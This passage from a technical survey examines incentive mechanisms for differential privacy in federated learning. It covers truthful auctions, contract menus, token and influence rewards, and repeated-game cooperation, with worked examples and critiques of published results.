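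This works because a client's threshold price depends only on what the other clients claim. Its own claim decides only whether it sells at that price, and an honest claim makes it sell exactly when the price covers its cost. Reporting its true cost is therefore a client's best choice whatever the others do, a property called dominant-strategy truthfulness. The server pays 6 in total for privacy losses that cost the clients 3, and the extra 3 is what it pays to get honest reports.

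The rule does not stop clients from colluding. If the client with rate 4 claims 5.9, it still sells nothing, but the three sellers now receive 2.95 each and could give that client some of the money. Hospitals that have worked together for years could easily make such an arrangement.

### Clients that understate their budgets

When clients can sell different amounts, a single price for everyone no longer guarantees honest reports. Suppose the server wants a total budget of 1.5 and pays every seller the rate of the first unit it leaves unbought. The client with rate 1 can sell 0.6, and the others can sell 0.5 each. If everyone is honest, the server buys 0.6 from the client with rate 1, 0.5 from the client with the next lowest rate, and 0.4 from the client with rate 3. The first unbought unit belongs to the client with rate 3, so the price is 3 and the client with rate 1 gains 0.6 × (3 − 1)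 = 1.2. If that client claims it can sell only 0.5, the server buys all 0.5 from the client with rate 3. The price is then set by the client with rate 4, and the gain rises to 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, removes this temptation. It pays each client what the other clients claim it would cost them to replace its units. Without the client with rate 1, the server would need another 0.1 from the client with rate 3 and 0.5 from the client with rate 4, at a cost of 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. If the client with rate 1 reports honestly, it receives 2.3 and gains 1.7. If it offers only 0.5 units, it receives 2 and gains 1.5. When all clients sell the same amount, VCG gives the same payments as the threshold auction.

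### An auction for privacy

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) began the study of markets in which people sell differential privacy. In its model, an analyst wants to know how many of n people have some sensitive trait, such as a medical condition. A hospital already holds the answers, so people can lie about their cost rates but not about the trait.

They first prove that an accurate count requires a little privacy loss from almost everyone. If the analyst wants an error below 25 in a group of 1,000, with a probability of at least two thirds, at least 900 people must each accept a privacy loss of at least ε = 0.01. Otherwise more than 100 people would have a smaller loss, and at least 50 of them would share the same true answer. Switching those 50 answers would move the true count by 50, but the probabilities of the published estimates would change too little for the error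 to stay below 25 with the required probability both before and after the switch.

Buying the same privacy loss from k of n people and nothing from the rest is enough, up to a constant factor in the error. The analyst adds up the k answers, assumes that half of the other n − k people have the trait, and adds Laplace noise with scale n − k. Each seller's privacy loss is then 1/(n − k), with δ = 0. With 950 sellers out of 1,000, each loses 0.02 and the error stays below about 80 with probability at least two thirds. With 990 sellers, each loses 0.1 and the error stays below about 16 with the same probability.

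Ghosh and Roth's first auction, FairQuery, has a fixed sum B to spend. It sorts people by their claimed rates and takes the largest k for which

v_k/(n − k) ≤ B/k

It pays each seller B/k or v_(k+1)/(n − k), whichever is smaller. With the five clients from the example and B = 6, the auction buys from three of them, each has a privacy loss of 1/(5 − 3) = 0.5, and each receives 2. (The count itself would be useless for so few people.)

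Selling is more complicated here than in an ordinary auction because each person's privacy loss depends on how many others sell. Adding a fourth seller to the three would double everyone's loss to 1 and raise the minimum total payment from 4.5 to 16. Ghosh and Roth prove that FairQuery is nevertheless truthful and individually rational and never spends more than B. Among truthful auctions that buy the same amount from every seller at the same price, none gets a more accurate count for the same budget. Their second auction, MinCostAuction, fixes the accuracy instead of the budget and uses VCG to keep the payment low.

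### When the cost rate is itself sensitive

These guarantees cover the trait but not the cost rate. Ghosh and Roth give the example of a woman who values her privacy much more after visiting an oncologist. Anyone who sees her new rate can guess why it rose. A threshold auction can reveal such rates even to other clients. In the five-client example, a seller that receives 2 for a budget of 0.5 can calculate that the first excluded client claimed a rate of 4, which would be a privacy problem if that client were the HIV clinic.

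If rates can be arbitrarily high, the analyst cannot solve this problem by treating the rate as private data too, protecting it with differential privacy and paying people for any loss. Ghosh and Roth prove that, in this case, no individually rational auction that asks people for their rates and protects them can estimate the count to within an error smaller than n/2. The analyst could achieve an error of n/2 just by guessing n/2.

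The proof starts from the fact that a useful estimate must differ between a population where everyone has the trait and one where few people do. The n people's privacy losses must therefore add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, whatever their rates. The payments must cover each person's privacy loss multiplied by their rate. If everyone's rate were at least 1,000, the analyst would have to pay at least about 288, so a payment of 200 would prove that someone's rate is lower. But under differential privacy with δ = 0, an outcome that is impossible for one set of rates must be impossible for all of them, so the analyst can never pay 200. The same argument with higher rates rules out every other finite sum.

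Setting a maximum rate avoids the contradiction, but people with higher rates then stay away, so the count leaves out those who care most about privacy. Ghosh and Roth consider this unsatisfying because an auction was supposed to prevent this bias.

### Offers that everyone is equally likely to accept

Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, avoid the impossibility by having the analyst make each person an offer to accept or reject, instead of asking for their rate.

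The offer must not attract one group more than another. Suppose people with a certain diagnosis have cost rates spread evenly between 0 and 10, and everyone else has rates spread evenly between 0 and 2. At a single price of 1.6 per unit of privacy loss, 80% of the second group would accept but only 16% of the first. If 1,000 people had the diagnosis, 160 would accept, and an analyst who assumed an 80% acceptance rate would estimate that only 200 people had it.

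The analyst therefore chooses one acceptance probability, say 80%, and finds the price for each group at which 80% of its members accept. In this example, the prices are 8 for people with the diagnosis and 1.6 for everyone else. Everyone receives the same contract, which lists both prices. The analyst checks a person's data only if they accept, and then pays them the price for their group. Because both groups accept equally often, a person's decision reveals nothing about whether they have the diagnosis.

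The analyst counts the people with the diagnosis among those who accepted, adds Laplace noise, then divides by 0.8. For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 people with the diagnosis, Fleischer and Lyu's formula gives an error below about 41 with probability at least two thirds.

A payment of 8ε would still reveal the diagnosis to anyone who saw it, so the analyst adds noise to the payments too. At ε = 0.1, a person with the diagnosis would receive 0.8 on average, and the noise has a scale of 6.4, the difference between the two prices. About 44% of these people would owe money. The contract covers each person's cost on average, but many people would refuse a contract under which they might owe money.

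The analyst must also know how cost rates are distributed in each group. If the rates of people with the diagnosis really ranged up to 16, only half would accept, and the estimate would be 625 instead of 1,000. Fleischer and Lyu assume that these distributions are public and correct, that an analyst can verify each person's data, and that privacy costs are proportional to ε. A national survey might estimate the distributions, but ten hospitals are too few to show how the cost rates of HIV clinics differ from those of general hospitals. Verifying the data would defeat the purpose of federated learning unless a trusted third party did it.

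### Contracts with a menu of noise levels

The server can also offer a contract menu to learn clients' cost rates without asking for them directly. Each item pairs a noise level with a payment, and a client reveals its cost rate by choosing one. *Pain-FL* (Sun, Che and colleagues, 2021) uses such menus for federated learning with mobile users. In each round, a user agrees to one item, adds the specified noise to their gradients and receives the payment.

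Suppose half the clients have a cost rate of 1 and half a rate of 2.5. The server knows this but not which rate each client has. The noise term in the convergence bound is proportional to the clients' noise variances, and so to 1/ρ_i. Let the harm to the server from each client's noise be 4/ρ_i.

If the server knew every client's rate, it would pay exactly v_iρ_i and choose ρ_i to minimise 4/ρ_i + v_iρ_i, which gives ρ_i = 2/√v_i. It would buy a budget of 2 from the first type for a payment of 2, and a budget of 1.26 from the second type for 3.16. But if it offered both options as a menu, the low-cost clients would also choose the second, because they would gain 3.16 − 1.26 = 1.90 from it and nothing from the option meant for them.

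A working menu has to satisfy two kinds of condition. Every client must be willing to take part, and every client must prefer its own item to the other. Two of these conditions determine the payments. The high-cost clients receive just enough to take part, 2.5ρ_H, since paying them more would only make their item more tempting to the others. The low-cost clients receive ρ_L + 1.5ρ_H, which leaves them with the same gain of 1.5ρ_H whichever item they choose. (The server can add a tiny amount to make them strictly prefer their own.) Averaged over the two types, the server's total loss is

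½(4/ρ_L + ρ_L + 1.5ρ_H) + ½(4/ρ_H + 2.5ρ_H)

The terms with ρ_H add up to ½(4/ρ_H + 4ρ_H), which is lowest at ρ_H = 1, while ρ_L stays at 2. The table shows the finished menu, with noise levels calculated for 100 rounds and a sensitivity of 0.002.

| Item | Budget ρ | Noise level σ | Payment | Gain for rate 1 | Gain for rate 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 2 | 0.010 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
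| High noise | 1 | 0.014 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The server buys less from the high-cost clients than it would if it knew their rates, because each unit it buys from them also raises what it must pay the low-cost clients. It treats their cost rate as 4 instead of 2.5. *JSAM* adds a surcharge to cost rates for the same reason.

If the server misjudges how many clients belong to each type, it pays more than necessary, but clients still choose honestly. Misjudging the clients' cost rates is worse because it can drive clients away. If the high-cost clients really had a rate of 3, they would lose 0.5 on the item meant for them and would not take part.

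The number of comparisons between items grows quickly with the number of types, reaching 90 for ten types. *Carpe Diem* (2025), which designs contracts that reward clients for joining training early and contributing more effort, uses a standard simplification. If more willing types get more demanding items, it is enough to check that the least willing type will take part and that every other type does at least as well with its own item as with the item for the type just below it. For ten types, this leaves one participation condition and nine comparisons.

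Sun and colleagues derive optimal menus for servers that know users' privacy preferences and for servers that don't. The menus minimise the final model's error within the server's spending limit, and under them no user loses by taking part or gains by misreporting their preferences. *Optimization Design for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous 6G Networks* (2023) reports that Pain-FL's models had a lower convergence error in experiments than models trained with uniform payments.

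If the contract is repeated in every round, a client's first choice reveals its type, and the server could then stop offering the menu and pay each client only its cost. A low-cost client that foresaw this would choose the high-noise item at the start. It would gain 1.5 from either item in the first round, but choosing the high-noise item would bring it 1.90 instead of nothing in every later round. Clients will therefore choose honestly only if the server commits to the same menu for all of training.

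### Auctions built for federated learning

In *FL-Market* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2021), a model buyer purchases noisy gradients from data owners through a broker, with a new auction in each round. Each owner reports how much it values its privacy, the largest privacy loss it will accept and how many records it has. The broker then sets each owner's privacy loss and payment. To be truthful, the auction must make honest reporting of all three each owner's best choice. An owner has no reason to overstate its maximum privacy loss, because *FL-Market* treats any loss above the true limit as an infinite cost, but it might gain by understating that maximum.

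The auction must also produce an accurate gradient within the buyer's budget. Zheng and colleagues know of no formula that meets all these requirements, so they train a neural network to set the privacy losses and payments. Their approach builds on RegretNet, a general method for learning auctions from simulated bids. During training, an algorithm searches for each bidder's most profitable lie. The gain from that lie is the bidder's regret, which the training penalises. Zero regret for every possible bid would mean exact truthfulness, but training only makes regret small on the bids it samples.

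RegretNet assigns items by lottery, which suits privacy less well than goods such as paintings because randomising the privacy loss increases the average noise. If an owner has an equal chance of a privacy loss of 0.5 or 1.5, the average loss is 1, but the average noise variance is 2.2 times what it would be with a fixed loss of 1. Zheng and colleagues' version, DM-RegretNet, assigns each owner a definite privacy loss. A separate optimisation step chooses the weights on the gradients to minimise an upper bound on the error. In their experiments, DM-RegretNet produced more accurate models than RegretNet and came closer to truthfulness.

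*PrivAim* (2022) also protects the bids, because an untrusted server could infer sensitive information from them. It applies differential privacy to the clients' models and their true costs, and it selects clients by data quality as well as cost. Hiding a bid makes exact truthfulness difficult, because noise in a bid has the same effect as a lie. In the five-client example, a client whose claim of 3 became 4.5 through noise would lose its sale. *PrivAim* proves a weaker property, Δb-truthfulness, which limits what a client can gain by lying but does not rule out a gain. It also proves that clients do not lose by taking part. Its experiments showed gains of at least 21% in social welfare and 6% in model accuracy over the best earlier methods.

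*Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism with Personalized Privacy Protection in Federated Learning* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also combines an auction with privacy protection that differs from client to client.

*Privacy as Commodity* makes the strongest claim of truthfulness, with a theorem that covers both the cost rate and the budget. The theorem applies to PAC, a threshold auction with the same rule as FairQuery. PAC ignores the budget a client declares and assigns every seller a privacy loss of 1/(n − k), where n is the number of clients and k is the number of sellers. A client therefore gains nothing by misstating its budget, but it may lose more privacy than its budget allows. With 100 clients and 90 sellers, each seller has a privacy loss of 0.1, even one whose limit is 0.05. In Ghosh and Roth's auction, 1/(n − k) matches the noise to the error from guessing the answers of people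 who do not sell. The rule has less justification here because a server that trains a model does not guess those answers.

The paper's main mechanism, MFG-RegretNet, is a trained network like DM-RegretNet that also receives the average of all bids, a mean-field estimate of the competition. It pays clients a learned fraction of their bids, so a higher bid could bring a higher payment. The penalty on regret is meant to remove this incentive, and the paper claims only approximate truthfulness for the network. With 100 clients, MFG-RegretNet had the lowest average regret of the learned mechanisms, while PAC and VCG had almost no regret.

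The experiments also included CSRA, an earlier auction for federated learning with differential privacy. The server could spend up to 50 per round. The clients' surplus is the total payment minus their privacy costs, and the accuracies are for moderately uneven data.

| Mechanism | Payment per round | Clients' surplus | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | 8.2 | 4.1 | 92.6% | 36.8% |
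| VCG | 8.2 | 4.1 | 92.6% | 36.4% |
| CSRA | 31.8 | 29.5 | 90.1% | 27.4% |
| RegretNet | 49.2 | 36.5 | 92.8% | 36.6% |
| DM-RegretNet | 49.4 | 36.6 | 92.9% | 35.4% |
| MFG-RegretNet | 50.0 | 37.2 | 92.4% | 36.0% |
| Training without noise | none | none | 92.6% | 36.7% |

*Privacy as Commodity* counts a high total payment as a success and calls it revenue, but the server is the buyer, so the payment is a cost to it. With PAC, which is provably truthful, the server paid about a sixth as much as with MFG-RegretNet, and the difference in accuracy was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

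Most of the auctions match the accuracy of training without noise, which is surprising. The largest privacy loss per round in the main setting was ε = 5, for which the paper's formula gives a noise level of 0.62 for each parameter. After averaging over 100 clients, a model with 10,000 parameters would receive noise with a length of about 6 in every round, although clipping is supposed to limit the updates themselves to a length of 1. That much noise should reduce accuracy well below the noiseless result. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about which auction produces the better model under real privacy protection.

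MFG-RegretNet's clearest advantage is speed. With 500 clients, it took about 1.5 milliseconds per auction, roughly a hundredth of the time that PAC, VCG and CSRA needed. But the three slower methods still took less than a fifth of a second, which hardly matters when clients train for five passes over their data in each round.

The paper also treats each of the 200 rounds as a separate auction, so a client cannot limit its total privacy loss over training. Reporting truthfully in one auction may no longer be best for a client that has to decide how much of its budget to save for later rounds.

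### What an honest report is worth

Honest cost reports improve the model by letting the server buy more privacy from clients with lower privacy costs. To measure the improvement in the two-type example, suppose five clients have a cost rate of 1, five have a rate of 2.5, and the server spends 30 in total. The other values match the earlier convergence examples, with equal weights and the best number of rounds in each case.

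| What the server does | Budget at rate 1 | Budget at rate 2.5 | Best number of rounds | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every rate and pays each client's cost | 2.32 | 1.47 | 515 | 0.034 |
| Offers the menu | 2 | 1 | 484 | 0.044 |
| Pays the cost each client claims | 1.2 | 1.2 | 474 | 0.048 |

In the last row, every low-cost client claims a rate of 2.5, so the server buys the same budget from everyone at the same price. With the menu, clients choose honestly, but the server recovers only about 30% of the difference between the last row and the result with known rates. The rest goes to the low-cost clients as payment for choosing honestly.

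In *JSAM*'s experiment with CIFAR-10 and similar data, the server paid about 40% more when the cost rates were private than when it knew them, for nearly the same accuracy. A federation of hospitals that have already shared their cost rates with a trusted coordinator could avoid this extra payment, but it would rely on the hospitals' goodwill rather than their self-interest for truthful reports.

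### Honest costs and dishonest noise

All of these mechanisms assume that a client adds the noise it agreed to. Zheng and colleagues explicitly assume that owners may submit false bids but follow the protocol when they add noise. Pain-FL and MFG-RegretNet also leave each client to add its own noise after the server has set the level.

If this assumption fails, so do the proofs of truthful cost reporting, because they rely on the client bearing the privacy cost of what it sells. A client that plans to add unlimited noise bears none. In the threshold auction, the client with rate 6 could claim 0.5 and win a place. The three sellers would then receive 1.5 each. An honest seller with rate 6 would lose 1.5 at that price, but this client would gain 1.5. The auction would replace the client with rate 3, which might have sent a useful update, with one that sends only noise. If all five clients planned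 to cheat, each would gain from any positive price, so their claims and the price would fall towards zero, and the server would get three useless updates.

A server that weights updates by the privacy budgets it bought gives the cheating client full weight, so one very noisy client can spoil the average and seriously harm training.

*JSAM* refers to ReFL, a system by Tang and colleagues that uses reputations to find clients who secretly add too much noise and to limit the harm they do. The server could also check clients at random, if it can find a way to verify noise without seeing it, but in an auction, withholding payment from clients that fail is not enough. A client that would profit from selling honestly risks losing that profit if it cheats, but the client with rate 6 would earn nothing by being honest, so it has nothing to lose. If the server checks a quarter of the sellers and always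 detects excess noise, it needs a fine of at least 4.5, three times the payment of 1.5, to keep that client out.

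## Can access to the model or influence over it replace money?

Organisations that train a model together usually want the model more than money, and they have to fund any payments themselves. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, add that organisations may face legal and decision-making difficulties if they pay each other. The server can instead use access to the model and influence over it as rewards, because it already controls who receives the model and how much each update counts.

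Access to the model can replace money. In the example of 16 identical hospitals with equal weights, each unpaid hospital chooses σ = 8 and has a cost of 1.06, although everyone's cost would fall to 0.50 if they all chose σ = 2. Suppose the server gives the model only to hospitals whose noise level is 2 or less. Each hospital would still prefer to add more noise, so it chooses exactly 2. This rule works as long as a hospital's cost of training alone is above 0.50.

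### Tokens that buy the model

Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025), in *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, use tokens to control access to the global model. The server publishes how many tokens a client earns per round for each privacy budget ε, and the price C of a new global model. Each client then commits to one ε for all of training. The first model is free, but clients have to buy later ones with tokens.

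Tokens expire after n rounds, and a client may not train from a model more than n rounds old. The server picks the smallest privacy budget it finds acceptable, ε_a, and sets the reward for it at C/n tokens per round, where C is the cost of a model. Suppose a model costs 6 tokens and n = 3, so a client using ε_a earns 2 tokens per round. A client that adds more noise and earns 1.5 per round has only 4.5 tokens after three rounds. It cannot buy the new model and its old one is out of date, so it can no longer take part in the federation. A client that adds less noise and earns 3 per round has 9 tokens, and the 3 left after it buys the model expire unused.

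Every client that takes part therefore chooses ε_a, and this is a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that one client adding less noise does not noticeably improve the model. This assumption is doubtful for a federation of three, but if it is wrong, clients would at worst add less noise than the server requires.

The server does not need to know anyone's privacy cost to set this up. A client whose cost is too high simply leaves. If V(t) is the value of the round-t model to a client, and c(ε_a) its privacy cost per round, it continues only if

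V(t + n) − V(t) ≥ n · c(ε_a)

Later rounds improve the model less, so the average gain per round is largest when n = 1. Pagoti and colleagues also divide the clients into groups that take turns. With two groups, each client loses privacy in only one of every two rounds but benefits from the model's improvement in both, so it stays longer.

They tested the scheme with three and ten clients on MNIST for 50 rounds and on CIFAR-10 for 30 rounds. All clients used the same ε, and the experiments recorded when they stopped taking part:

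| ε per round | MNIST (50 rounds) | CIFAR-10 (30 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Clients stay to the end | Clients stay to the end |
| 17 | They leave at round 42 | They stay to the end |
| 20 | They leave at round 28 | They leave just before the end |
| 25 | They leave after round 10 | They leave early |

With two groups of five, clients with ε = 20 stayed for all 50 rounds on MNIST, and those with ε = 25 stayed until round 32. (For ε = 25 without groups, the paper gives round 10 in one place and round 18 in another. Its formula for the model's value fits round 10 better.)

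Pagoti and colleagues plot the accuracies but do not give numbers. When three clients with different digits stopped receiving the model, their accuracy fell sharply. With ten clients it fell only slightly, so the threat of losing the model may be weak once training is well advanced. They compared their scheme with an earlier token scheme without strategic clients, in which a noisy client has to save up tokens and so receives the model less often. Under the earlier scheme, ten clients with privacy budgets (ε) from 1 to 25 received the model at different intervals. Under the new scheme, all ten had ε = 15 and received it every round. But the experimenters chose the budgets in both cases, so the comparison does not show that clients would choose 15 themselves.

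The rounds in the table also come from formulas, not from the trained models. The model's value depends only on the round number, rising by about 27 units in round 4, 10 in round 28 and 7 in round 42, whatever noise the clients add. CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST only because its training ends sooner. The formula also leaves out the extra noise from taking turns, since averaging five updates instead of ten makes the noise in the average about 41% larger. The privacy budgets offer little protection, because even ε = 15 allows an output to be about 3.3 million times as likely under one input as under another, and clients use that much in each round.

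### How the server learns what to reward

The server in this scheme accepts each client's declared ε without checking it. Pagoti and colleagues argue that clients have no reason to overstate ε, because tokens are not money and a noisier model would hurt the client too. But clients want the model, and they need tokens to get it. In the unpaid game, a hospital chose σ = 8 despite the harm to its own model, and that harm is no greater here. If one of the 16 hospitals declares σ = 2 but uses σ = 5.3, its cost falls from 0.50 to 0.39 and it still gets the model. If all of them lie, tokens no longer depend on the noise, and the hospitals return to σ = 8.

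Sim and colleagues do not verify the noise that parties declare either, and suggest legal contracts and trusted data-sharing platforms. The server could instead score the uploads and award tokens for the scores. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. Thirty clients trained a digit classifier for 20 rounds, with ten taking part in each round. Some clients sent random noise or zeros. The score was the cosine similarity between a client's update and the average of all ten updates, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and about 0 if their directions are unrelated.

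The average contains a tenth of each client's own upload, so even pure noise resembles it a little. The resemblance is about

(length of the client's upload) / (10 × length of the average)

As training converges, the honest updates shrink and so does the average. Between rounds 2 and 10, the average's length fell from 1.73 to 0.43, while the noise kept a length of about 2.1. The similarity score of pure noise rose from 0.12 to 0.50. One version of the scheme split the reward equally among clients who proved that their score exceeded a fixed threshold. Under this rule, cheating clients captured about 2.4 times as much as when rewards were proportional to the scores, and late in training they could take most of the tokens. A server that checks uploads needs a threshold that changes as the model converges, or a comparison that excludes the client's own upload.

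*OPTION*, by Pan, Lu and colleagues, also lets clients buy the model with credits, but estimates an update's value from the improvement in test accuracy. It is meant to stop clients from downloading the model without contributing, in federations where clients upload at different times. This price does not depend on the noise clients declare, but it requires test data that the server and the clients accept as fair.

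### Influence as a reward

In *WinFLoRA*, every client receives the model, and clients that add less noise have more influence over it. The clients are organisations that adapt a large language model to their own tasks. They leave the original model unchanged and train an adapter, a pair of matrices A and B whose product is added to the model's weights. An adapter usually has less than 5% as many parameters as the model. Each client adds Gaussian noise to both matrices before uploading them.

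To estimate a client's noise, the server takes the other clients' adapters, subtracts their mean and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then removes the part of the client's own adapter that lies in these directions. What remains should be mostly noise, so the server uses its average squared size per parameter as the estimate of the client's noise variance. Because the server finds the directions without using the client's own upload, this method avoids the bias that Sendros and colleagues found. In the experiments, the estimates differed from the true noise by less than 1% on average.

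The weight is inversely proportional to the estimated noise level:

w_i = (1/σ_i) / (1/σ_1 + … + 1/σ_N)

This is milder than weighting by precision. In the earlier example where one of ten clients adds a tenth as much noise as the others, that client's weight is 53% instead of 92%.

A client's utility in each round is the model's accuracy on its own data plus γ_i σ_i/σ_max, where γ_i is its preference for privacy, σ_i its noise level and σ_max the largest noise level allowed. With γ_i = 0.5, going from no noise to the maximum adds as much utility as 50 percentage points of accuracy. Each client sets its noise to 0, 10%, 50% or 100% of the maximum. It keeps a running average of the utility from each level, adds a bonus for levels it has rarely tried, and picks the level with the highest total.

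### Does the game have an equilibrium?

The proof in *WinFLoRA* treats training as a game whose state is the current global model. A strategy gives, for each possible model, the probability of choosing each noise level. The proof assumes that training pulls the model back from extreme values. Under this assumption, if all clients keep their strategies, the model changes at random but settles into a stable long-run pattern, so each client has a well-defined average utility. A client's best responses to the others' strategies form a convex set that does not change abruptly when those strategies change. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a set of strategies that are all best responses to each other.

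One step of the proof requires the next model to depend continuously on the current one. But a tiny change in the model may make the strategies jump from one noise level to another, which breaks the continuity. This problem disappears if the model can take only finitely many values, as on a computer. Even then, the theorem shows only that an equilibrium exists. There may be several, clients that learn by trial and error may not reach any of them, and the noise in equilibrium may be high.

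### What the experiments found

Ten clients with 500 training texts each adapted two language models, TinyLlama and GPT2-Large, over 20 rounds. Their privacy preferences were drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.5. Two of the five comparison methods, FedIT and Flora, combine the clients' adapters without regard to noise. In two more, the clients also adapt their noise from round to round. The fifth, FedMT, is based on the payment scheme by Mao, Ma, Liao and Chen, in which clients that raise their noise pay those that lower it, but FedMT uses weights instead of money. The table shows the results for AGNews, a task of sorting news items into four topics. Accuracy is averaged over all rounds, and noise is given as a share of the maximum.

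| Method | TinyLlama accuracy | TinyLlama noise | GPT2-Large accuracy | GPT2-Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | 24.6% | 0.574 | 65.3% | 0.547 |
| Flora | 22.6% | 0.574 | 62.5% | 0.547 |
| FedIT, clients adapt noise | 27.4% | 0.675 | 59.0% | 0.569 |
| Flora, clients adapt noise | 26.8% | 0.616 | 52.8% | 0.560 |
| FedMT, clients adapt noise | 53.5% | 0.606 | 56.7% | 0.509 |
| *WinFLoRA* | 75.2% | 0.574 | 79.8% | 0.547 |

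On two other text datasets, WinFLoRA beat the best comparison method by 3 to 11 percentage points.

Most of the gain comes from better averaging rather than lower noise. FedIT and Flora had the same average noise as WinFLoRA, yet with TinyLlama they did no better than random guessing (25% accuracy). When clients adapted their noise under ordinary averaging, they usually added a little more than under WinFLoRA, so the weights do seem to give clients an incentive to add less noise. But the effect is small, and in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, clients added less noise under FedMT than under WinFLoRA.

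The reward was also too weak for clients that cared a lot about privacy. When the average privacy preference rose from 0.3 to 0.7, accuracy with TinyLlama fell from 83.5% to 30.7%. Still, clients gained from taking part. With TinyLlama, their average accuracy was 14 to 22 points higher than if each had trained alone without noise, which a client doesn't need if it uploads nothing.

### When influence is worth having

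More weight helps a client only if the client wants a different model from the others. Suppose nine hospitals would do best with some parameter at 0, and a tenth, with unusual patients, would do best with it at 1. As in the earlier example, the losses are quadratic with a curvature of 1. The table shows what happens under WinFLoRA's weights when the tenth hospital changes its noise.

| Tenth hospital's noise | Its weight | Its loss from a model that suits the others | Noise level in the average, relative to equal noise |
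|---|---|---|---|
| Half the others' | 18% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Same as the others' | 10% | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Twice the others' | 5% | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.50 | 1.11 |

The unusual hospital has a reason to limit its noise, because more noise lowers its weight and makes its patients matter less to the model. A hospital with typical patients does not have this reason, because it would get a model that suits it anyway. Adding unlimited noise would make that model only 11% noisier, or 1% noisier with 100 hospitals.

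WinFLoRA's weights may not reduce noise at all among hospitals that only want the common model. With precision weights, all but one of the unpaid hospitals prefer unlimited noise. With WinFLoRA's weights, the 16 identical hospitals are in equilibrium when they all choose σ = 8, at a cost of 1.06, just as with equal weights. Each hospital loses as much by adding noise as it would with equal weights, because its lower weight cancels part of the noise but also part of its useful signal.

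The experiments partly agree. As the clients' data became more alike, the average noise rose from 0.51 to 0.88 of the maximum with GPT2-Large. With TinyLlama it rose from 0.49 to 0.65 and then fell back to 0.58. When the number of clients grew from 6 to 14, the average noise fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with TinyLlama and from 0.71 to 0.49 with GPT2-Large, which is harder to explain. *WinFLoRA* attributes this to stronger competition for influence, but each client's share of the weight shrinks in a larger group, so there is also less to compete for. Noise may matter more to clients once the model is good enough for noise to affect its accuracy.

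The server is most likely to misjudge the clients that value influence most. A clinic with very unusual patients could look noisy even if it added little noise, as with Hong and Duan's penalty, and here the server would give it less weight. This error was small in the experiments, but the clients in them had different mixtures of the same topics, not entirely different kinds of data.

### A better model for cleaner data

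Even if all clients want the same model, the server can reward low noise by giving noisier clients a worse version. Sim and colleagues do this for models such as Bayesian linear regression, where a short list of totals contains everything the model needs from a dataset. Each client adds Gaussian noise to its totals and sends them once to a mediator, along with its number of records and its noise distribution.

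The mediator starts from a prior, its beliefs about the model's parameters before seeing any data. It values a party's contribution by how far the noisy totals move these beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Noisier totals move them less on average. This method needs no test data, so the parties do not have to agree on whose patients should be in a test set. To compute each party's model, the mediator first multiplies the combined totals by a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the full model and 0 gives back the prior. It solves for the factor that gives the party a model of the value it has earned.

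At least one party gets the full model, and each party's model is worth at least as much as one trained on its own noisy totals. A hospital might still prefer not to join if it could train a better model on its own exact records. Withholding accuracy also has a drawback that withholding money does not. If the model predicts sepsis, patients at the hospital most careful about privacy get the worst predictions.

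### Losing future rounds

Organisations often train together more than once. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* gives the example of MELLODDY, a drug-research project with 17 partners, and assumes that banks might train a new model every month and hospitals every week as their data change. A client that cheats in one run can lose the benefits of later ones.

In that paper's model, each client chooses how many of its records to use. In a single run, apart from the free riders described earlier, at most one client uses only some of its records and the rest use all of them. Under the long-term agreement, some of the free riders are expected to contribute. If any client breaks the agreement, all clients permanently return to their single-run choices. This threat is believable because those choices are an equilibrium, so no client gains by refusing to carry it out.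 In simulations, the best agreement of this kind cut the number of free riders by up to 99.3% and raised the amount of data used by up to 82.3%.

The same reasoning applies to noise. Suppose the 16 hospitals agree on σ = 2 and return to σ = 8 if one of them cheats. Let a hospital's patience be the value it puts on the next run relative to the current one, between 0 and 1. It keeps the agreement if

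patience ≥ (cost of cooperating − cost of cheating) / (cost after the breakdown − cost of cheating)

The three costs are 0.500, 0.388 and 1.063, so a patience of about 0.17 is enough. Every hospital must meet its own threshold, which is higher for those that gain most from cheating.

This assumes that the others notice at once. If they need k runs to notice, the hospital's patience raised to the power k must be at least 0.17. Its patience must then be at least 0.70 for five runs and 0.84 for ten. The paper avoids the problem by assuming that the server can verify contributions, for example with secure hardware. Such hardware could confirm how many records a client used, but it would also have to control the client's noise.

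Cooperation also breaks down if clients know which run is the last. They have no future benefits to lose in that run, so they all choose σ = 8. Behaviour in the run before it then has no effect on the last run, so clients have no reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first run. A single training process with a fixed number of rounds has the same weakness.

Returning to σ = 8 also hurts the honest hospitals, so they might prefer to forgive the cheat. Expelling the cheat would hurt them less. The other 15 could agree on a new noise level, and each would have a cost of 0.508 instead of 0.500, plus whatever they lose without its data.

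*Enforcing differential privacy in federated learning via long-term contribution incentives* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes how ReFL, the reputation system that *JSAM* refers to, identifies clients that add excess noise. Their models perform badly, but so do those of honest clients with few records early in training, so the server would lose useful data if it removed every poor performer. Over many rounds, the two kinds of client show different patterns of performance. ReFL uses these patterns to assign reputations and gives clients with bad reputations less weight in the average. With cheating clients present, its accuracy was between 0.77% and 81.71% higher than that of existing methods.

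Reducing a client's weight protects the model, but as with WinFLoRA, it is a weak punishment for a client that only wants the common model. To deter cheating, a federation could use the reputations to decide whom to invite to the next run. It would need to be sure that a hospital with a low reputation had cheated and was not just treating unusual patients.

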